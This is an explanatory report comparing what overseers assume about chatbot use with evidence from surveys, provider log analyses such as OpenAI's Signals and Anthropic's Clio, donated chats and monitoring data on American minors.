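# What parents, regulators and developers assume chatbots are used for, and what people do with them

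## Who oversees chatbots and what they need to know about use

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which can produce a new reply to almost anything a person types. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict likely next words. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had taken it up by July 2025, but that despite the rapid adoption of chatbots, "little is known about how they are used".

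Parents decide what their children may do with chatbots, legislators write laws about them, and the companies that build them choose what to test and what to forbid. All of them rely on assumptions about who uses chatbots, how often and for what. If those assumptions are wrong, even a careful rule can fail to help the people it was meant for.

### One chatbot, many uses

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose chatbots, which their makers offer for many kinds of task. A single account can be used for help with homework, debugging code, asking about a rash and, within whatever limits the maker sets, roleplay with the chatbot as a girlfriend. Uses vary widely even within one age group. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 57% had used chatbots to look for information,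 47% for fun and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Use also varies by place. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and self-reflection in Brazil. Use changes with experience too. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) began with a narrow set of uses and only later used ChatGPT for sensitive matters such as health and mental health, so a year-old description of someone's use may be out of date.

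Other companies sell companion products, which are chatbots marketed for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples, and Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 such platforms in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*. Companion use, by contrast, means using any chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, whatever its maker markets it for.

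Most companion use seems to happen on products not sold as companions. In a survey of 2,028 people for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, a broad category that includes social interaction as well as support. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology bills for the state's legislature, notes that in the same research only 5% of the people who used AI for emotional support did so on a chatbot built and sold for companionship.

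The product label gives some indication of how a chatbot will behave, but little of what a given person is doing with it. JCOTS also cites an exercise in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis on 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion products.

### Who decides, and what they can see

An overseer is anyone who sets limits on a chatbot or its use. The overseers in this report are parents, legislators and regulators, and developers, meaning the companies that build and run chatbots.

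Parents make household rules, and they tend to judge chatbot use by its purpose. In the Pew survey, 79% of parents were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to look for information, but only 18% were comfortable with its use for emotional support or advice. The controls companies offer are less precise. As JCOTS describes them, Google's Family Link lets a parent switch the chatbot on or off for a child under 13, Meta gives parents some idea of the topics their teenager has been discussing with AI, and OpenAI lets a parent link accounts. An on-off switch cannot allow homework help while blocking personal disclosures. Beyond these controls, parents depend on what their child tells them, which may not be much. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by an American children's advocacy group, asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether a chatbot had ever shown or told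 them something that wasn't OK for their age. Of those who said yes, a third had told a trusted adult.

Legislators write the laws on chatbots and regulators enforce them. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed such laws. Legislators and regulators probably see the least chatbot use at first hand. Companies guard their data and test reports, so governments have to piece together their own evidence slowly from surveys, academic studies, lawsuits and whistleblowers, a problem JCOTS calls "information asymmetry". Some public bodies can do better. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own surveys and trials. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they had evaluated the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions". The FTC sent the orders to OpenAI and Google's parent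 company as well as to Character.AI, so it was asking about companionship as a use of chatbots, not only about companion products.

Developers decide which tests a model must pass and what the finished product will refuse, allow or restrict by age. They also hold the usage log, the stored record of conversations, and no parent or legislator has anything comparable. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* used software to sort 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts, without any researcher reading a message.

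Even so, a developer's view has gaps. Each company sees only its own product, so a student who does homework on ChatGPT and talks to a boyfriend on Character.AI looks like a different sort of person to each. The company also doesn't always know who is typing. OpenAI inferred gender from users' names in its study, and it now estimates from behaviour which users are under 18. Somebody also has to choose the categories before software can sort anything into them, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that such a scheme will pick up the uses its designers anticipated more readily than others. OpenAI's heading "Practical Guidance" doesn't distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice.

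### Use assumptions

A use assumption is a belief about who uses a chatbot, for what and how often. People state some of these assumptions openly, so anyone can compare them with data. For example, Common Sense Media called the use of AI companions "mainstream teen behavior" in its press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

Other assumptions about use are built into a rule, a test or a product, and may never have been stated. For example, Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* reports that the final text of China's interim rules on human-like AI applies to "sustained emotional interaction services" but not to question-answering and productivity assistants. This distinction is sensible if people form attachments to the emotional services and only look things up on the assistants, but not if they confide in the assistants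 too. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) similarly argues that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act had traditional AI applications in mind. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data but not what a person tells a chatbot.

Safety tests also rest on assumptions about how people use chatbots. Developers and outside evaluators measure a model's safety on a test set, which is a collection of prompts or conversations. If nearly all of the prompts are in English, or if the prompts that express distress are about nothing else, the testers have in effect assumed that real users behave that way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella expect such evaluations to miss the typical conversation in the four countries they studied, where use is multilingual and people mix personal disclosure with ordinary requests.

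Minimum ages are less clearly assumptions about use. When Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) was published, OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and Anthropic required them to be at least 18. A company can set a minimum age without assuming that everyone obeys it. It does make that assumption if it designs or tests its product as though everyone does.

An assumption written into a rule is harder to correct than one a person holds, because a survey can change the person's mind without changing the rule. A legislator may know that teenagers confide in ChatGPT and still vote for a definition that leaves it out. Beliefs may also matter more in AI law than in older fields of law. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues this on the ground that AI is new, fast-moving and poorly understood, even by experts.

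An overseer can be wrong about whether people use chatbots, what they use them for, or which products they use. Parents of American teenagers, for instance, report less chatbot use than the teenagers do. McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that the UK government was wrong about both purpose and product when it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s in June 2026. McStay and a colleague had screened 1,279 British teenagers and found that about 79% had used an AI companion. Of those users, 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they used. Their most common reason was getting advice, while romance and sex came last at around 5%.

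The article doesn't settle whether the British plan is sound. McStay chaired the group that wrote the technical standard the article recommends as a remedy, and teenagers may be shy about reporting romance to a survey. The plan would also restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots more widely, though nobody has yet defined the phrase. More fundamentally, a rare use can be dangerous. JCOTS found that the documented cases of emotional harm generally involved intimate or romantic interaction or mental health support. McStay's figures are good evidence that a rule confined to romance products would miss most companion use, but they don't show that romance is the wrong thing to restrict.

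### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about what people do with chatbots comes from a handful of sources:

- Self-report is what people say about their own use when a survey asks. It can cover every product at once, and non-users too, but it depends on memory, candour and the wording of the question.
- Device records are data collected on the user's phone or tablet, such as which apps someone opened or what they typed. A record that someone opened ChatGPT at midnight establishes use and timing, and leaves the purpose open.
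- Usage logs are the provider's own stored conversations. Outsiders mostly learn of their contents through privacy-preserving analysis, in which software sorts the chats and releases only aggregate results.
- Collections of shared or donated chats let outside researchers look at the conversations themselves. WildChat, the source for *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), offered people free chatbot access in return for permission to record them. *ShareChat* (2025) brings together conversations from five products. The catch is who takes part: Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors were people who do paid online micro-work, and two thirds were men.
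- Counts of online posts treat what people write about chatbots, on Reddit for example, as a trace of use. During one outage of Character.AI, the UK AI Security Institute saw posting in a forum for its users surge to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Evidently some users minded a great deal, but a forum cannot tell anyone what fraction of all users they were.

These sources can give very different impressions of chatbot use. JCOTS mentions a long-running study of online posts in which therapy and companionship together are the top use. OpenAI's analysis of its own logs found that self-expression is a niche activity.

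### From a measurement to a rule

Usually, someone measures how people use chatbots, and overseers form a belief from the result. They base a rule or test on that belief, and the rule or test then protects people or fails to cover them. One well-known figure can be traced through most of these steps.

In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers for Common Sense Media, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once (Robb and Mann, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 2025). JCOTS cited this figure, among much other evidence, in its August 2026 report, which advised Virginia's legislators to reintroduce chatbot legislation and define "AI chatbot" broadly. The definition matters because the two bills JCOTS had been studying covered different chatbots. The House bill covered systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, while the Senate bill covered almost any open-ended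 chatbot whose operator had at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. If a teenager confides in ChatGPT, the Senate bill would apply, but the House bill might not. A small companion app that a teenager is attached to would come under the House bill but might have too few users for the Senate bill.

An overseer's belief can differ from the evidence because the overseer is uninformed, as with a parent who has never asked, or because the two rely on different definitions. JCOTS also quotes Pew's survey of American teenagers, in which only 9% used Character.AI, far below the 72% that Robb and Mann reported for companion use. The two results are compatible because Robb and Mann told their respondents that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted.

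A gap can also be a measurement artefact, produced by the method of measuring. In comments to Education Week (2025), Robb wondered whether some of the teenagers counted in the 72% had confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT, even though the question defined the term. Robb added that many of them were probably using companions anyway. A legislator who quotes 72% as the share of teenagers with an AI friend is wrong either way, because 33% of the teenagers surveyed said they used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, and 46% described them as a tool or program.

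## How providers analyse conversations, and what they find

The companies that run chatbots can count conversations instead of relying on surveys. They have two main ways to do this without anyone reading the chats, and the two are prone to different errors. OpenAI chose a set of categories in advance and had a language model sort messages into them. Anthropic built a system called Clio, which groups similar conversations first and then names the groups.

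### Sorting messages into categories chosen in advance

*How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues in September 2025, describes OpenAI's method. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later used the same main title for their study of donated chats.) The researchers began with randomly selected messages that people sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

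The sample excludes business accounts, people who weren't logged in and under-18s, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. David Deming, a co-author of the study, also told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the analysis left out minors. OpenAI has since turned the study into Signals, a regularly updated public dataset. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals excludes minors based on the age users report, so a 15-year-old who gave a false adult birthdate is still in the data as an adult.

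Signals also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who told OpenAI not to train models on their chats. People may well be more likely to delete or withhold conversations they find embarrassing. If so, the published shares understate sensitive uses, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

After the software draws the sample, a language model removes names and other identifying details from the text, and the software detaches each message from the user's account. The model probably misses some details. Identifying details had also been removed from WildChat, the public collection of recorded chats, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found personal details in more than 70% of the WildChat queries it examined.

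Next, another model labels each message. In Signals this is GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the message, up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation and an instruction that defines the categories. OpenAI has published these instructions. The model uses one to judge whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work, with "does ice reduce pimples?" given as an example of one that isn't. It uses another to sort messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing", where the user wants a task carried out, and "expressing", which covers everything else. A third lists 24 topics, such as translation, computer programming, and relationships and personal reflection. If a conversation covers several topics, the model must pick the one most relevant to the last message.

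The researchers checked the model's labelling on conversations from WildChat, comparing its labels with ones people had assigned. They couldn't use ChatGPT users' messages for this because the method was designed so that nobody would read them. A critique on the website Thoughtful Technologist points out that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another.

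Chatterji and colleagues added privacy protections when they studied how ChatGPT use relates to people's jobs. They used a secure system that gave the research team no access to individual records, and they reported no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

A rise or fall in emotional use between the 2025 paper and Signals could come from a change in sampling alone. The 2025 paper drew conversations at random and then took one message from each, whereas Signals draws messages directly. If nine conversations about homework had two messages each and one about a breakup had 82, the breakup would have a 10% share under the paper's method and an 82% share under Signals' method. OpenAI notes only that the change causes some variation in the shares it reports.

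### What differential privacy adds

Publishing only totals doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose a company reported how many messages about divorce came from a small town, then reported the number again after one more resident signed up. Anyone who compared the two totals might learn that the new user had written about divorce.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of inference. Before publication, software adds random noise to each count, enough that the results would look much the same whether or not any one message had been in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single message, let M be the procedure that produces the published figures, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair,

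P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. OpenAI set ε to 2 in the first release of Signals, in February 2026. Since e² is about 7.4, including a particular message can make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. OpenAI set δ to one divided by the number of messages in the period.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one message could change. In Signals, a message can enter up to 21 of the published breakdowns, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, which gives a maximum combined effect of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. If δ is one in 100,000, OpenAI's formula then calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 14 messages on each count. (OpenAI actually adds less, because publishing figures from a sample already gives some protection.)

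Noise of that size hardly matters for the main global results, because Signals samples 100,000 messages a month and a topic with a 2% share has about 2,000 of them. It would matter a great deal for a topic with 30 messages in one American state. This is one legitimate reason for a provider to publish results only for broad categories and large regions.

OpenAI's methodology page describes differential privacy as hiding the presence of "any single individual (or small group)", but the guarantee in the technical documentation applies to individual messages. Someone who wrote 200 messages about the same illness would therefore get weaker protection than someone who wrote one. The risk is probably slight in practice, because at July 2025 volumes a sample of this size would include roughly one message in 770,000. Differential privacy also protects only the published figures, not the original conversations,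 which stay on the company's servers.

### Grouping conversations first and naming them afterwards

Anthropic wanted a method that could turn up uses nobody had anticipated, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the result. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, for instance of the task the user wanted done. Software records simpler facts too, such as the number of turns.
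2. Another program converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides them into groups. It assigns each description to the nearest of a set number of central points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until little changes.
3. A model receives a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it.
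4. Since there may be thousands of groups, the software arranges them under broader headings. "Assistance writing a dark comedy" might come under "Writing assistance".
5. Analysts browse the headings and groups on a kind of map, which they can colour by language or by length of conversation.

To protect privacy, the models that write the descriptions and summaries have instructions to omit private information, and Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such a system, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private details. Anthropic counts even details about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private.

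Clio's output is ordinary text, which makes a formal guarantee such as differential privacy hard to apply. Anthropic relied on testing instead, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model invent 19,476 chats on known topics and ran Clio on them. Clio put 94% under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are presumably messier, though. The researchers warn that the model writing the descriptions may misread slang or miss sarcasm, and that grouping works less well for conversations that don't fit one topic. A teenager who jokes about wanting to die in the middle of a chemistry question would be hard to classify for both reasons.

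The minimum group size also removes anything that only a handful of people do from the results, however serious it is, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic can see rare uses that its published research leaves out, because it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check for its own safety investigations. In those investigations, a few authorised staff can also trace results back to accounts.

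### What the ChatGPT logs contain

Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. According to the Harvard Gazette, 18- to 25-year-olds send nearly half of messages.

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. The number of work messages also more than tripled, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, but personal messages grew about eightfold.

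Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations under three broad topics: practical guidance (which includes tutoring and health advice), seeking information, and writing. Only 4.2% were about programming. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares that figure with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude.

The finding most relevant to companion use is that just under 2% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues (Euronews, 2025). United Nations University gives more exact figures of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role-play.

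Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of messages. At 2.6 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 49 million. The share is a poor guide to how many people sent them, because a few users might send most of those messages or many might send one or two each. A later section deals with converting shares of messages into numbers of people.

OpenAI has since published newer figures. *From asking to doing* (2026), from August, reports more than 1 billion users and a rise in images and other media to 7.8% of messages. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed people who signed up after mid-October 2025. After six months, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That fits what participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* described. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

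Signals now runs to September 2026 (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026) but still covers only personal accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that leaving out its business and education products understates use at work and in schools.

### Why other products look different

Tamkin and colleagues found a different mix in a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at more than 10% of conversations. Categories for writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. Smaller groups of conversations were about interpreting dreams or had Claude run a tabletop role-playing game. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese dealt with elder care more often than average.

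Anthropic later used Clio to look specifically for emotional conversations. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, published in June 2025, puts them at 2.9% of conversations, with companionship and role-play together below 0.5%. Anthropic had first removed requests to write stories and other content, so a romance that a user framed as fiction may not have counted. Anthropic also found that long conversations which began as counselling or coaching sometimes turned into companionship, a change that a single label for the whole conversation can hide.

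The closeness of 2.9% and 1.9% is only somewhat reassuring, because the first is a share of conversations and the second a share of messages, and the two companies defined the category differently. Both also studied chatbots that people mostly choose for other reasons, so the figures can't be applied to Character.AI or Replika.

Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) covers 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant and analyses use on phones and computers separately. Health was the most common subject on phones at every hour, while work was more prominent on computers during office hours. A study of office computers alone would have missed much of this personal use.

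OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from many apps to many companies' models. Its *State of AI* (2025) analysed traffic of about 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Role-play accounted for roughly half of the tokens sent to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Some of the gap between half and 0.4% reflects real differences between users. Developers who build role-play apps often want models with few restrictions, which gives them reason to choose open-weight ones. But much of the gap probably comes from measuring use in tokens. A role-play session can run to many thousands of tokens, because the app resends the story so far with each new message, whereas a question about a recipe takes a few dozen. Role-play may therefore account for half of the tokens but a far smaller share of sessions, and a still smaller share of people. OpenRouter's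 figure shows that there is a large amount of role-play that the logs of ChatGPT and Claude cannot record, but it is not good evidence of what the public does with chatbots.

### What the categories hide

The examples in OpenAI's instructions show what the 1.9% contains. "Im feeling worried" goes under relationships and personal reflection, as does a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary. A request for tips on reducing stress goes under health and self-care. "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" goes under games and role-play, along with a word game and an imaginary trip to space. Telling ChatGPT about an awesome day and asking how its day was counts as small talk, which is another separate topic.

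The 1.9% is therefore a poor estimate of companion use, because it includes some ordinary advice about relationships and leaves out the message that most clearly asks for a romantic companion. The figure is reasonable for OpenAI's purpose, which was to show how messages divide among 24 topics, but it shouldn't be cited as the share of ChatGPT use that is emotional.

Changing the definition changes the result considerably. Euronews also reported that 11% of messages fell under "expressing", more than five times the share for relationships. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied similar labels to their donated chats, but defined expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. By early 2026, the end of their data, this label covered about a fifth or more of conversations in each country.

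Part of the reason is that people who express feelings usually also ask for something. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations, 100 from each country, and found that nearly all contained a request. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. A young person in India described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap would be acceptable there. Under OpenAI's definition, a message that asks for advice counts as asking, however much distress it expresses. The two figures, a fifth and 11%, are therefore compatible, and neither measures loneliness.

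Labelling errors also distort rare categories more than common ones. Suppose that 2% of messages are about relationships, and that a model labels 90% of these correctly but wrongly adds 1% of all other messages to the category. It will report 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%, and roughly a third of the messages in the category won't belong there. With the same error rates, a category with a true share of 30% comes out at about 28%, and only one message in 40 is misplaced. These error rates are invented. OpenAI's check is too small to provide good ones for the relationships category, because its 149 WildChat conversations would include only about three on the subject if WildChat had the same mix as ChatGPT.

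Anthropic found a related problem with the classifiers it uses to flag harmful content. When Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a second model's ratings, the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But in a group about unrestricted fictional role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. They had also wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV. Some of the unflagged role-play may have been harmless, but a classifier that performs well on average can still be weak on the kind of use that most worries overseers.

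### What providers choose to publish

*How People Use ChatGPT* has seven authors, six of whom had OpenAI affiliations. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, and the authors offer their code on request. There's no sign that they hid an awkward result, and their finding that people mostly use ChatGPT outside work doesn't obviously help OpenAI sell to businesses. The more serious limitation is that OpenAI decides which questions anyone can use the data to answer.

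OpenAI (2026), for example, introduced its Signals dataset to support workforce decisions and economic policy. It therefore publishes detailed figures on work, including a breakdown by 332 work activities, with the rarer ones combined. But the first release merged the 24 topics into seven. Relationships, small talk and role-play all became "self-expression", so nobody could use the files to find out whether the 1.9% had risen. OpenAI evidently has finer categories, because its June 2026 analysis of how many tasks people try used a classifier with 53 of them.

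Privacy explains only part of this. Small categories need more protection, but a global monthly figure for relationships would rest on about 2,000 sampled messages, more than enough to withstand the noise. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They also acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage data, so providers have a reason to keep it private even when publishing it would serve the public.

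Anyone can download and reuse the Signals files, but they contain only totals. The instructions for the classifiers are also public, so researchers can repeat the method on other conversations. Nobody outside the company can rerun it on the original conversations, apply a different definition of companionship to them, or read a sample of the messages a model labelled as small talk.

### What outside researchers can check

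Public collections of conversations avoid this problem, because anyone can read and relabel them. WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, hold roughly a million conversations each. *Trust No Bot* found that almost 15% of the WildChat queries it examined mentioned a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use. This is well above OpenAI's figure of 1.9% for relationships, but OpenAI counted messages by their main topic, while the WildChat figure includes passing mentions.

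The people who contributed to WildChat and LMSYS weren't typical users, either. They had to find an unfamiliar website, and on WildChat they agreed to let strangers see what they wrote. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think this tilts both collections towards technical users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on them, they found a great many requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test what a model could or would do in LMSYS. Free access without an account may also attract people who'd rather not make certain requests under their own name, so it isn't clear whether sensitive topics are over- or under-represented. OpenAI tested its labels on WildChat, so any peculiarity of WildChat's users also affects the official figures for ChatGPT, at least a little.

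Donated chats come from people's ordinary accounts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked participants to download their whole ChatGPT history with OpenAI's export function. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each participant's self-reported age and gender.

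The researchers applied OpenAI's topic labels to these conversations and also grouped them from the bottom up, much as Clio does. The labels produced a breakdown close to OpenAI's global one, with practical guidance at 28.8%, so people with no access to the company's logs have partly confirmed its findings. The grouping showed patterns that the labels had hidden. Conversations about self-reflection and emotions were one of the five largest groups in Brazil, at 5.5%, but weren't among the top 15 in the other three countries. Health, broadly defined, made up 17.3% of conversations in Brazil. Online earning, which has no label of its own in OpenAI's scheme, was a large group in India and Pakistan.

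Whole histories also show how one person's use changes over time. For 449 long-term users, the researchers compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and for 81% of individuals. New users with different habits can't explain the rise, because the comparison follows the same people. However, it includes only people with at least 30 conversations over at least a year, so it would miss anyone who tried confiding in ChatGPT and soon gave up.

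Language also differed between kinds of conversation. In India, 88.6% of the conversations in which people wanted a task done were in English, but only 68.7% of the expressive ones were. Most of that gap seems to come from subject matter, since it nearly disappears among conversations on the same topic. Whatever the cause, an English-only test set is most likely to leave out the conversations in which people say most about themselves.

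Donation has its own biases. Participants have to be willing to sell their chat history to researchers, which must put off some people with a great deal to hide, and others can delete conversations before exporting the rest. Many of the micro-workers in this study were also students, which helps explain why work made up only 18.5% of the Indian conversations. People who use Gemini or the assistant built into WhatsApp don't appear. The researchers also used OpenAI's models to label the conversations, so consistent errors by those models could affect both their results and OpenAI's. They did check the labels against human ones and, unlike OpenAI's researchers, could do so on the conversations they were studying.

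## What children and teenagers do with chatbots

OpenAI's published figures exclude users who gave an age under 18, so the largest study of chatbot use can't show how children use them. Researchers have instead used monitoring software on children's devices or asked the children themselves. Both methods show that practical help is the most common use. It's much harder to say how common romance, sex and confiding are.

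### What 3,363 children typed

The most detailed record comes from Aura, an American company that sells parents an app for monitoring their children's phones and tablets. The app has an optional keyboard that records what the child types. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, analyses what 3,363 American minors typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025.

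The researchers grouped the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one date. A child who used both ChatGPT and Character.AI on a Tuesday would contribute two. The researchers chose whole days because chatbot sessions vary so much in length that a shorter window would have split long conversations.

They then settled on 11 themes, taking some from Robb and Mann's survey of teenagers and adding others as they read. Violence became a theme only because they kept noticing it. One of OpenAI's language models labelled every day, and a day got a label if the theme came up even once. Many days have several labels, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

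| Theme | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62% |
| Violence, including violence in role-play | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| Other role-play, neither romantic nor sexual | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like talk | 6% |
| A greeting or nothing of substance | 5% |
| Requests for sexual information or images | 3% |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% |
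| Practice for real social situations | 3% |
| Support for anger or frustration | 1% |

Some of these themes are broader than they sound. Tool use includes asking for a story about dragons as well as getting help with a maths problem, so the 62% isn't a measure of homework. Violence includes a fictional character blocking a punch, so the 15% isn't the share of days on which a child wanted to hurt someone. The same label also covers explicit role-play that was both violent and sexual. The researchers came across a lot of this, and violence and sexual role-play often appeared in the same app on the same day.

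The 3% figure for sadness and anxiety may understate how often children turn to chatbots when they're unhappy. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some may cope through role-play instead of asking for help. If a child writes a scene in which one character comforts another, the model would probably label it as role-play, even if the child was unhappy at home.

The labels are accurate enough to support the finding that tool use is far more common than sexual role-play. Two people agreed on 80% of the 40 records they both labelled, and their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. On 360 records that people had labelled, the model's average F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly added themes lower the score. Errors of that size could easily change the order of themes that each appear in around 3% of records,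 since 360 records with the same mix as the full data would include only about 11 for each.

### Younger and older children

Tool use appeared on about 80% of days among 16- and 17-year-olds, but on only 47% to 53% of days among children under 12. Violence, sexual role-play and romantic role-play were all more common among the younger children. Violence appeared on 15% to 24% of their days, compared with 6% to 8% for the 16- and 17-year-olds. Sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of the younger children's days and romantic role-play on 6% to 14%, compared with 2% to 8% for each among the older group.

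Sexual role-play seems to be roughly as common in the early teens as among children under 12, and to become less common at around 16. Only 429 of the children had a recorded age under 12, and they contributed about a tenth of the days. Even at the top of the published ranges, the under-12s and the 16- and 17-year-olds together account for less than a quarter of the days with sexual role-play. The rest of those days came from children aged 12 to 15 or of unknown age, and made up about one in six of that group's days.

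The figures for the youngest children are also the least reliable. Aura takes a child's age from the birth year the parent enters, and its records included eight one-year-olds. Either the parents mistyped the year or somebody else was using the device. The researchers combined everyone recorded as under 10 into a single group of 98, but this doesn't correct the figures if an older sibling was typing.

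The figures for under-12s may also be a poor guide to the average 11-year-old. Maheux and colleagues report that an earlier paper based on the same Aura sample found that about 20% of 10- to 12-year-olds used chatbot apps on their own devices. In an Australian survey in early 2026, 64% of children that age had used an AI assistant at some point. The countries and dates differ, but much of younger children's use is probably in a browser, at school or on a parent's phone. Those with a chatbot app on their own device may be unusually keen on role-play.

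The figures don't show that children grow out of role-play, because the study compares different children of different ages. Parents may monitor a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old for different reasons, and the 17-year-old is probably better at avoiding monitoring, for example by borrowing a friend's phone.

### Which apps, and how much children write

Role-play and violence were concentrated on companion products such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai, and tool use on general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT alone accounted for 77% of the days that included tool use.

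But ChatGPT has so many users that it appeared under every theme. More than 450 children talked to it as a friend, more than 250 sought support for sadness or anxiety, and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play. About six in ten of the 417 children in the study who sought support for sadness or anxiety on any app did so on ChatGPT at least once, compared with about a fifth of those who used any app for romantic role-play. A rule that applied only to companion products would therefore cover much of the romantic role-play but miss many requests for support with sadness or anxiety.

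Children typed the most words on days that included violence, followed by days with sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Maheux and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these uses are more engaging. That's plausible, but their method would produce some of the pattern anyway. One mention is enough for a label, so a child who writes 3,000 words of an adventure story is more likely to include a fight than one who asks for a synonym. Role-play also needed at least two turns to count, so the shortest days couldn't be labelled as role-play.

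Counting days understates role-play's share of what children write, because an evening of romantic role-play and a single question about photosynthesis each count as one day. OpenRouter's token counts, by contrast, give role-play too much weight.

Most of the children weren't heavy users. The median child used these apps on four days out of a possible 273, while the most frequent user did so on 247. A minority of enthusiasts therefore contributed most of the days, and the shares in the table describe their habits more than the typical child's. (The shares of children, such as the 16% who ever engaged in sexual role-play, belong to the next section.)

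### Who is in the Aura data, and what is missing

Aura's customers paid between about $5 and $16 a month for the app, and nearly all of the children had Apple devices. The keyboard was optional, and users could turn it off at any time. If there is no text from a child on a given day, the researchers can't tell whether the child didn't use chatbots or used them without the keyboard.

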